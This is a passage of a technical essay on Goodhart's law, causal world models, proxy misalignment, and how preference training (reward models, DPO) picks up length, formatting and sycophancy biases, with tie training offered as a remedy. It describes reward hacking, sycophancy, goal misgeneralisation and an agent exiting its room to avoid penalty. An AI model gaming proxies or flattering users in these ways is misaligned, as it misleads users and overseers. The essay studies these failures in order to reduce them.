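An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects to the phrase "world model" because the theorem shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains a separate model that it consults. The post also criticises the assumption that the agent is told what has changed, since real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer the second point in their paper by noting that adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard as adapting to a known one, so it requires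 any knowledge that adapting to a known shift does.

The theorem implies that a model that remains causally confused cannot be robust to all these shifts. It does not imply that training on more text will remove the confusion, so it doesn't settle the argument about scale. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model from training data that leave the causal structure undetermined.

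A later result concerns agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent's policy encodes the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The error in a probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals and δ limits how far the agent's success rate falls below the best possible. If P is 0.5, n is 101 and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have learned these probabilities at all. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment.

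Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. If two variables always change together, the agent can use that correlation to plan without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once something intervenes on one of them.

### Why a causal model does not settle the goal

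These theorems do not show that the agent has the goal its designer intended. Richens and Everitt treat the utility function as given, and they also prove the converse result that the same causal model can serve any utility that depends on its variables. A salvage company that profits from shipwrecks needs the same knowledge of storms as a sailor who wants to avoid them. Better causal knowledge can therefore make an agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal, as in goal misgeneralisation.

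*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can infer from an agent's past behaviour about its choices in new conditions. In one example, a medical AI has accurately learned the effects of two treatments. It then has to treat patients taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. For each treatment, the observer works out the lowest advantage over the other that the AI could believe it has, on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer can rule out the AI choosing the other treatment only if this value is above zero.

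Even if the AI pursues exactly the health outcome that the observer measures, the lowest values are −0.4 for one treatment and −0.8 for the other, so the observer cannot rule out either. If the AI instead pursues a proxy that is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the lowest values fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer can assume nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, both fall to −1, and the AI's past behaviour does not limit which treatment it will prefer.

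## Selecting for high proxy scores

A proxy can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. An employer who tests a thousand applicants and hires the top scorer has not changed anyone's score, but that person is still probably less able than the score suggests, because reaching such a high score usually takes luck as well as ability. How much this matters depends on how the luck is distributed, whether it is related to ability, and what else sets the highest scorers apart.

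### Goodhart's remark and four mechanisms behind it

Goodhart's law comes from "Problems of Monetary Management", a paper that the economist Charles Goodhart gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. He suggested that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he has called this a throwaway remark. Most people now know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

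Neither wording explains why the relationship breaks. The researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then defined more formally:

- Regressional: choosing cases with a high proxy score also means choosing cases with a large error in their favour.
- Extremal: very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relation between proxy and target no longer holds.
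- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the target, as the sailor did with the needle.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the fact that others rely on the proxy.

### Selection with normal errors

The regressional type is the easiest to calculate. Let G be a case's score on the target, and let the proxy be M = G + error. Suppose G and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. M then has variance 2, and its correlation with G is 1/√2, or about 0.71. On average, half of any proxy score comes from G and half from the error, so a case with M = 4 has an expected G of 2.

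| Cases selected by M | Average M | Average G | Correlation of M and G among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

As selection gets stricter, the average G keeps rising without limit, while the correlation among the selected cases tends to zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives formulas for both trends. For cases above a high threshold m, the average G is about m/2 and the correlation is about 1.41/m.

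The proxy still works even as the correlation falls. In every row, one more point of M predicts half a point more G. The correlation falls because the selected cases have similar M scores, so differences in M account for less of the variation in G.

The case that scores highest on the proxy is therefore rarely the one that scores highest on the target. *Why the tails come apart* uses an example in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. For every ten people more than four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are about 430 who are more than three above. Around ten of the 430 will also be more than two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but probably none of the most intelligent ten will be, so the richest person is likely to come from the larger group. The top scorer is still the best choice for someone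 who knows only the score, according to the essay.

An employer in this position should hire the top scorer but expect only half the advantage the score suggests. A second test with independent error would give an unbiased estimate of that person's ability.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this isn't Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect before the selection and is no worse afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. The objection seems right for normally distributed errors, except that the correlation coefficient falls.

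### Selection with heavy-tailed errors

Under a normal distribution, extreme values are so rare that a very high total usually combines two moderately high parts. In the example above, G = 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as G = 0 with an error of 10. If the probability density of each part were instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), the combination with G = 0 would be 3.7 times as likely as the other.

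A distribution with this property is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. To see how this affects selection, suppose half of a language model's answers are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0), and each answer's score is G plus an independent error. The table shows the share of good answers among those scoring above a threshold, for three kinds of error. The normal error has variance 1. The exponential error exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The power-law error, which is heavy-tailed, exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x of at least 1.

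| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To pass the threshold, a bad answer always needs an error one point larger than a good answer does. With normal errors, that extra point becomes harder to get as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, it divides the chance of passing by 2.7 at every threshold. With power-law errors, it hardly matters at high thresholds, since an error above 100 is only 3% less likely than an error above 99. In the last column, the best policy is to keep the top 56% of answers, and keeping only the top one in a million is barely better than picking at random.

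El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same rise and fall for power-law errors when G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also proved that the correlation between M and G among the selected cases becomes negative. This happens with the answers too, because the bad ones that pass score higher on average than the good ones. Power-law errors above x average 1.5x in this example, so at a threshold of 10 the bad answers that pass average 15. The good answers need an error of only 9 to pass, so those that do average 13.5 + 1 = 14.5.

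A high correlation in ordinary data gives little protection. For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive once it keeps less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the cases, where ρ is the correlation before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, this threshold is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general theorems, also assuming that G and the error are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, well-behaved and sufficiently heavier than G's, the average G among the selected cases returns to the average for all cases as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and G has no upper limit, the average G among the selected cases rises without limit. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to the heavy-tailed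 result, although the selected cases end up no worse on average than unselected ones.

The effect of selection depends on whether G or the error has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when both follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, the correlation between G and M among the top cases tends to 1. A venture with an extremely high valuation may then really be that good. If the error has the much heavier tail, the correlation collapses under selection, even when conditions stay the same and nobody games the score. The objection that regressional failure is only ordinary imperfection therefore does not apply to heavy-tailed errors.

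### When the error depends on the target

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify what can happen as the threshold rises into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation of M and G among selected cases | Average G among selected cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum | G has a heavier tail than the error |
| Benign | Tends to zero | Rises to its maximum | G and error both normal |
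| Weak | Not specified | Stays below its maximum | Good and bad answers with power-law errors |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum | Some heavy-tailed errors that depend on G |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for any case where the correlation becomes negative, so the answers with power-law errors are strong by their definition but only weak by this one.

For normal distributions, dependence between G and the error makes little difference. If G has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average G above a high threshold m is about

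m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This rises with m whenever a + c is positive, which simply means that M and G were positively correlated to begin with.

Dependence between G and the error can be disastrous when errors are heavy-tailed. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, G averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and large errors tend to occur where G is small. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the average G among cases scoring above 100 is about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. The lighter tail gives a lower average because it makes an error of 100 rarer, and in this example rarer errors occur only when G is closer to zero.

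El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which selecting for M drives the average G towards minus infinity. This happens because the error has a slightly heavier tail when G is worse. The error's average and variance are the same for every value of G, so checking those two figures would not reveal the problem.

Even light-tailed errors can make selection fail if they depend on G. Kwa and colleagues describe a G with a variance of 1 and an error that is normal with a variance of 4 when G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased and exactly equals G for the best cases. But G almost never reaches 10, so nearly all the cases that score 10 are mediocre ones with a large error. As the threshold rises, the average G of the selected cases approaches a limit of 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but mediocre cases with a higher G need a smaller error to pass the threshold.)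 If the error had a variance of 4 for every case, the average G would rise without limit.

Dependence between a proxy's errors and true quality may explain some failures that the tails of the error distribution alone do not. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. If such errors were independent of quality, optimising hard for the scores should keep improving the answers. But in earlier experiments on other reward models, the answers eventually got worse, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors depended on quality.

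Some critics think it is wrong to start by assuming that a proxy's error is independent noise, because a proxy can mean something different in a new domain. Places with more smiling faces usually have more happy people. But a search for as many smiling faces as possible might end with a warehouse of dolls, whose smiles give no information about anyone's happiness. Similarly, an expert's approval may be a good sign of a sound proposal until the search reaches proposals skilfully written to manipulate experts. In both examples, the error is large because of the kind of case the search found, so it isn't independent noise.

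In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 settings of the algorithm underestimates this feedback loop, but it still has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure gave a satisfaction score of 986, less than 2% of the 56,539 that the best setting would have given.

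### Extreme cases and adversaries

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal failure. In one, the same relation holds everywhere, but the model of it is too simple. Suppose the true relation between the goal G and the proxy M is G = M − M²/20, and all the data have M between 0 and 2. A straight line fits those data well, but it keeps rising as M increases, whereas G peaks at 5 when M is 10, returns to 0 when M is 20, and is −15 when M is 30.

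In the other form, the relation itself changes at some point. Wind speed increases with height in one way within the layer of air that the ground affects and in another way above it, so a rule learned from low masts fails for high ones, even if it was exactly right for the low ones. The smiling dolls are also an example of this form.

Adversarial failure requires someone who knows that the proxy matters. Suppose 10,000 people take the employer's test, and 50 of them have bought the answers. Those 50 and ten honest applicants get full marks. Cheats make up 0.5% of all applicants and 1% of the top half, but 83% of the people with full marks. An employer who only wanted to reject the bottom half could ignore the cheats, but one who hires only people with full marks will mostly hire cheats.

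Manheim and Garrabrant relate such cases to Campbell's law, the principle that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it. They separate these from cases where the person setting the measure creates the problem by paying for results. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which officials offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras.

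This is probably the closest of the four types to what Goodhart had in mind, since banks respond to the targets a central bank sets. *Goodhart's law* (2018), which appears to reproduce Goodhart's own later account, adds that the authorities also have an incentive to show success. They may change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate, so that they can report meeting the target.

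"Some Comments on 'Goodhart Taxonomy'" argues that the taxonomy's adversarial type is too broad, because it includes both rewards whose best possible outcome is not what the designer wanted and rewards that have the right best outcome but mislead a learner before it gets there. In one example of the second kind, an agent learning to cross a room could end an attempt without penalty by walking out of bounds. Staying in the room usually earned negative reward, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible.

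The same critique notes that the other types are defined by statistics or causes, while this one is defined by the presence of another agent, which makes it hard to show that the types don't overlap. They do overlap, since the cheats also produce an extremal failure from the employer's point of view, in that full marks indicate something different from ordinary good marks. In his reply, Manheim accepts much of this and argues that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The classification works better as a list of things to check than as exclusive categories.

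### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can also mislead without any error in its score, by omitting something that competes for resources with what it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

Suppose a hospital divides a budget of 10 between operations, x, and aftercare, y. Its value to patients is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either does less good than the one before. An official who can measure only operations tells the managers to maximise √x. The hospital starts with x = 2 and y = 8.

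| Operations (x) | Aftercare (y) | Proxy, √x | Utility, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility rises only until the split is even and then falls. More than half of that fall comes from moving the last unit, which adds only 0.16 to the proxy. Data from other hospitals might not have shown that this would happen. If their budgets differed but they all divided the money evenly, utility would be exactly 2√x at each hospital, and its correlation with the proxy would be 1.

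Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows any number of attributes, each with a lower limit. Increasing any attribute raises both utility and resource use, but the proxy covers only some of the attributes. They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit. Otherwise, moving some resources from an omitted attribute to one that the proxy covers would raise the proxy, so the optimisation could not have finished.

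Whether that final state is bad depends on the utility function and the constraints. Their main theorem considers, for each level u, the set of states that the available resources allow and whose utility is at least u, ignoring the lower limits on attributes. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, a large enough change in any direction either requires more than the available resources or makes utility fall below u. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually brings utility down to any level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, this result fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

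The hospital cannot spend less than zero on aftercare, so its utility cannot fall below 3.16. Losses become unlimited if utility is instead −e^(−x) − e^(−y) and y can be negative, with x + y still equal to 10. Utility is then about −0.01 when the split is even, −148 when y is −5, and −22,000 when y is −10.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimising a proxy built from any two of these eventually leaves overall utility below its starting level.

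Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that the proxy will do harm, because the lower limits may be high enough to prevent harm. Suppose the hospital starts with 2 units in operations, 2 in aftercare and 6 unspent. Its utility is 2.83, so even the lopsided final state, at 3.16, is an improvement. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

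Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in any state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower limit. Optimising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its lower limit, and that every possible state with that attribute at its lower limit is worse than the current state. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. The hospital meets both conditions when it starts from 2 and 8, because no budget without aftercare gives a utility above 3.16. It meets only Minimal Balance when it starts with 6 units unspent.

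Neth's conditions are easier to apply than compactness, but the results still describe the end of the process and do not show how soon the harm will begin. The results also depend on competition for resources. If the hospital found a surgical technique that reduced the need for aftercare, operations could increase without harming patients. NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) records a similar concern among the paper's reviewers about how far its results apply to real settings.

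### How hard to select

One remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. In the hospital, an extra unit of operations is worth about 0.35 at the start and an extra unit of aftercare about 0.18, so it makes sense to maximise operations at first. The two values are equal when the split is even, and the official should stop increasing operations at that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly trading the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one, with all the others held fixed, leads to the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its value, and that someone who could do so would have little need for a proxy.

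Neth's more modest suggestion is to optimise the proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling, but that can be hard to tell if the effects are delayed or something else affects the outcome. Another option is to limit the optimiser's power. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theorem that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. With any smaller amount of information, some proxy still allows a sufficiently limited agent to improve on the present situation.

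Strong selection is harmless when errors are light-tailed and independent of the target, and the highest scores arise in the same way as ordinary ones. Results then fall short of the scores, but stricter selection still improves the results. Strong selection is wasteful when independent errors have much heavier tails than the target, because it mostly picks out large errors and loses the gains that milder selection would have made. It is harmful when the highest scores come mainly from bad cases. This can happen because of how the errors arise, because someone is gaming the proxy, or because the optimiser takes resources from something the proxy omits. The correlation in ordinary data does not show which situation applies. It was 0.71 in the example with normal errors, where selection always helped, and 0.8 in the simulated recommender, where choosing the top score lost 98% of the possible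 benefit.

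## How preference training picks up correlated features

Developers of language models rarely have a ready-made test for a good answer, so they rely on scores learned from people's choices between answers. These scores can end up rewarding length, tidy formatting or agreement with the user.

### Learning a score from comparisons

Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. The judge may be a person or another AI model. A reward model gives each response a score, and the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's is the margin. Training treats the margin as a prediction that the preferred response wins with probability

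σ(margin) = 1/(1 + exp(−margin)).

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model assigns a 73% probability to that preference. The loss is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. This is logistic regression applied to differences between responses.

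Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy itself on the pairs. The policy's own probabilities supply the score:

score = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the base policy).

β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the base policy. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, so σ is only 53% and training keeps increasing the margin. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a reward model is a special case of DPO for linear models, so its analysis covers both methods.

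### Length, formatting and agreement

A comparison records which response won but not why. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one response agrees with an opinion the user has stated and the other disagrees. The judges consider only accuracy and make no mistakes, and the users happen to be right in 800 cases. The agreeing response then wins 800 times, so a model that favours agreement ranks 80% of the pairs correctly. In use, it will also agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. A model can learn to favour length and formatting in the same way if the people or models that write better answers also tend to write longer ones or use more lists.

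*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites findings from 2023 and 2024 that reward models often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful (Singhal and colleagues) and that sycophancy persists in models trained with human feedback (Sharma and colleagues). It also cites a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on models that overuse numbered lists and other stylistic markers.

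Such findings do not show whether the judges favoured length, or whether they chose soundly for other reasons and the model learned length instead. The mathematics below covers the second case.

### A set of comparisons with no wrong labels

In a hypothetical set of 160 response pairs, the judge always prefers the better response. Most pairs are close, with a quality difference of 0.2, and the rest are clear, with a difference of 2.2. The length difference is 1 if the better response is longer and −1 if it is shorter.

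| Pairs | Number | Quality difference | Length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, better response longer | 88 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Close, better response shorter | 40 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Clear, better response longer | 32 | 2.2 | 1 |

The theory depends only on five averages of the quality difference, c, and the length difference, s. The average of c is 0.6 and the average of s is 0.5. The averages of c² and s², known as second moments, are both 1, and the average of cs is 0.5.

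Suppose the policy's score depends on only these two features, and training has changed their weights by u and v from the base policy's. The margin on a pair is then β(uc + vs). Each pair pushes the two weights in the direction (c, s), with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(margin), and training settles when the average push is zero. For small margins, 1 − σ(margin) is close to 1/2 − margin/4. Putting this into the condition gives one equation for each feature:

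u × average of c² + v × average of cs = (2/β) × average of c

u × average of cs + v × average of s² = (2/β) × average of s.

With many features, the same condition reads Σθ = (2/β)μ, where θ holds the changes in the weights, Σ the second moments of the feature differences and μ their means. For the 160 pairs, leaving out the common factor 2/β,

u + 0.5v = 0.6

0.5u + v = 0.5

so u = 0.47 and v = 0.27. Length has more than half the weight of quality, even though quality alone would rank every pair correctly.

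The resulting policy misranks the 40 close pairs in which the better response is shorter, because 0.2 × 0.47 is less than 0.27. It ranks 75% of the training pairs correctly, but only 45% if the length difference is reversed in every pair, so that the better response is usually the shorter one.

### Two channels, and a case where they cancel

When the second moments are 1, the weight on the spurious feature is

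v = (2/β) × (m_s − r·m_c)/(1 − r²),

where m_c and m_s are the average differences in the causal and spurious features and r is the average of their product. Moya and colleagues identify a separate channel in each term of the numerator. Mean spurious bias, the term in m_s, arises because winners have more of the spurious feature on average. Correlation leakage, the term in r, arises because differences in the spurious feature go with differences in the causal one.

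In the example, mean bias adds 0.67 to the weight on length and leakage subtracts 0.40. If winners and losers had the same average length but r stayed at 0.5, leakage alone would give length a weight of −0.40, and the policy would learn to avoid long responses. That policy would also fail if the correlations changed.

Their theorem states that the spurious weight is "generically" not zero if either m_s or r is not zero. The word "generically" is needed because the two terms can cancel. If the average length difference is 0.3 instead of 0.5, m_s equals r × m_c, and the weights are 0.6 for quality and zero for length.

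"Generically" here means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so means and moments drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never land on one. But data are not drawn that way, and the exceptions include a natural case. Suppose the labels depend only on quality, and the average length difference is always half the quality difference, or 0.1 in close pairs and 1.1 in clear ones. Then m_s must be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Length carries no information about the winner beyond what quality provides, and a linear model that can measure quality perfectly gives length zero weight.

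The 160 pairs differ from this case because length is too informative in the close pairs. The average length difference in those pairs is 0.375, much more than half of 0.2, so length helps to identify the winner when quality differs only slightly.

A model also puts weight on features other than quality when it measures quality imperfectly. Suppose m_s is 0.3, but the model's estimate of each quality difference contains an independent error with variance 0.5. The second moment of the estimate is then 1.5, and the weights become 0.36 for quality and 0.12 for length. Length now improves the prediction because it compensates for the noise, much as the symptom did in the regression on patients. Since no language model judges quality perfectly, preference training is likely to put some weight on correlated features even when the labels are perfect.

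### The two assumptions

The derivation assumes that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes only the weights. It also assumes that margins stay small, as they do early in training or when the features predict the winner only weakly. Moya and colleagues calculate that replacing σ with a straight line introduces an error of less than 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, and less than 0.12 for margins between −2 and 2.

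The example only loosely satisfies the second assumption, because the clear pairs have a margin of 2.6. With the exact loss and unlimited training, the weights learned from these 160 pairs would grow without limit. The ratio of length to quality would shrink towards zero, because the weights of a linear classifier tend towards the same proportions as the smallest weights that separate the data. The first training step, however, moves the weights in proportion to the average differences, 0.6 for quality and 0.5 for length, so length starts with 83% of the weight of quality. The final ratio depends on when training stops.

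One of the simulations shows a similar pattern. The judge used only the causal features, which correlated with the spurious ones. The weights on the spurious features rose above the values the formula predicts and then drifted down, but they were still too high after 15,000 steps.

If the weights do settle at the predicted values, more data from the same source will not change those values, as in the regression on patients. It will only reduce the estimation error, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n training pairs. If the causal features keep the same averages under new conditions, the effect of those conditions depends on the spurious weight times the change in the average spurious difference, so the policy can even do better if the correlation strengthens.

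### Tests on a neural network and a language model

To test whether this happens without the linearity assumption, Moya and colleagues used a random non-linear function to mix causal and spurious features, then trained a small neural network on the result without showing it which features were which. When they reversed the spurious correlations, the network ranked about 25% of pairs correctly, half of what guessing would achieve. Its accuracy stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

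They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, to choose between two hotels described in prose. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and whether the amenities suited the guest. Street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees did not affect the right choice, but in the training data they correlated almost perfectly with the hotel's true quality. They trained the model on 5,000 pairs and tested it with these correlations kept, removed and reversed.

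| Training data | Correlations kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The language model still chose the better hotel 64% of the time, so it had also learned something about price and distance. The lower rows show results for a remedy based on the theory.

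These results do not clearly show that every spurious pattern in post-training does damage. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on arithmetic, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints. They planted patterns, such as an irrelevant date, in the correct answers in either 10% or 90% of the data. They then compared DPO with KTO, another preference method, and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the correct answers.

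Accuracy often fell when the share rose to 90%. It dropped sharply when "no answer" was the correct response to every question about a document, but in arithmetic it stayed about the same or rose slightly in several cases. DPO and KTO did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic and worse on most of the document tasks, where they scored about 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.40 to 0.48 for supervised fine-tuning.

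These results are compatible with the theory. Shuieh and colleagues tested on broader data without deliberately reversing the planted patterns, and a model can rely on a pattern with little loss in performance when the test data don't reverse it. They also compared 10% with 90%, so their comparison would not show a drop if the model already relied on the pattern at 10%.

### Why training on ties helps

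The remedy in the hotel experiment is tie training. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in spurious features. The developer adds ties to the ordinary comparisons, picks the "winner" of each tie at random, and leaves the loss function unchanged.

Random labels on ties help because a confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than a confident correct one lowers it. If the policy favours one response in a tie by a margin of 2, its loss is 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when it disagrees, or 1.13 on average. If the policy is indifferent, its loss is always 0.69. Since the two responses are equally good, the policy can become indifferent only by reducing the weight on the features that distinguish them. The weight on quality does not affect the margin in a tie, so training on ties does not reduce that weight.

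In the equations above, ties add nothing to the averages of c and s or to the product, but they add to the average of s². Suppose the developer adds 80 ties to the 160 pairs, and the responses in each tie differ in length by 2.

| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, length reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 comparisons | 0.47 | 0.27 | 75% | 45% |
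| 160 comparisons and 80 ties | 0.56 | 0.07 | 100% | 100% |

The weight on length becomes too small to outweigh even a narrow difference in quality, though it does not reach zero. With several spurious features, the proof that ties reduce reliance on them requires a further condition, which rules out unusual sets of ties that would increase that reliance overall.

In the neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70% when a quarter of the training pairs were ties. The improvement appeared only with larger training sets, because estimation error dominated in small ones. In the hotel experiment, ties made up 30% of the enlarged training set. The same number of ties with little spurious contrast raised accuracy under reversal to only 77%, compared with 87%, so the extra data cannot be the whole explanation. In a separate series of runs, most of the benefit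 came early, with the first 10% of ties adding 11 percentage points.

The language model trained on strongly contrasting ties did slightly worse with the correlations removed than with them reversed, probably because it still relied somewhat on the correlated features. Under reversal, two hotels of nearly equal quality also have nearly equal lobbies, so a small weight on lobby size rarely changes the choice. When lobby size is random, a large difference in size can outweigh a small difference in quality.

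### Who decides that two responses are equal

Tie training requires pairs of answers that are similar in quality but differ widely in other ways. The quality need not be exactly equal, and the language-model and neural-network experiments used near-ties. Developers who know which feature is causing trouble can change it directly, for example by padding an answer without adding content. They can also ask for a rewrite that changes many things at once while preserving quality, which may reduce the model's reliance on features nobody has thought of.

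But whoever judges the two responses equal in quality may share the bias towards length. Suppose a judge treats one unit of length as worth 0.3 units of quality. When this judge calls two responses equal, the longer one is worse by 0.3 units of quality for each extra unit of length. Training the policy to be indifferent between them pushes its weight on length towards 0.3 times its weight on quality. This would reduce the bias of the policy trained on the 160 pairs, whose ratio is 0.57, but increase the bias of a policy whose ratio is 0.1.

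Training on ties therefore cannot make a policy less biased than the judgements that produced the ties. It can still help if those judgements are more careful than the ones in the main dataset. For example, a developer might pay experts to spend an hour checking that two answers are equally good, then use the resulting ties to remove biases the policy learned from quicker judgements.

Developers can instead collect comparisons in which the shorter response is better. These are counterexamples to the correlation, like the photographs of cows on beaches. Each pair reduces the weight on length more directly than a tie does, but the developer has to know that length is the problem, and too many pairs would make the policy favour short responses. Ties don't overcorrect in this way because they stop having an effect once the policy favours neither length.

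### Choosing which ties to use

*Selective Tie Learning*, released in October 2026, aims to reduce the resources needed to train on many ties. A tie has no effect on training if the policy already favours neither response, so the method first trains a policy on the ordinary comparisons and then uses it to rank the available ties.

The more thorough version estimates each tie's influence, which is how much a small amount of training on it would reduce the policy's reliance on spurious features. This requires the gradient for every tie and an estimate of how sharply the loss on the ordinary comparisons rises as the weights change. For a given number of ties, choosing those with the largest influence is optimal to first order. This approximation ignores overlap between ties, so two similar ties may both have high estimated influence even though training on one makes the other less useful.

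The cheaper version ranks ties by the absolute size of the margin, which needs only the probabilities that the policy and the base policy give each response. If spurious differences among the ties follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2).

A tie with a margin of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

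The researchers tested both versions on a new hotel task and an emoji task. The emoji task used pairs of responses from a safety dataset, and the safe response was always preferred. The researchers inserted blue diamonds so that the preferred response usually had more of them. Each tie paired a safe response with the same text without diamonds. The table shows accuracy after the correlations were reversed, using 500 ties.

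| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 ties with large margins did better than 750 random ones. The ranking that took less work closely matched the thorough one on hotels and beat it on emojis.

A high score under reversal could also mean that the policy had learned the opposite shortcut, so the researchers also tested policies with spurious features that carried no information. In the linear simulation, accuracy on this test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with the 100 largest-margin ties. Using all 500 ties lowered accuracy in training conditions from 86.0% to 84.2%, as expected when a policy stops using a feature that was useful there.

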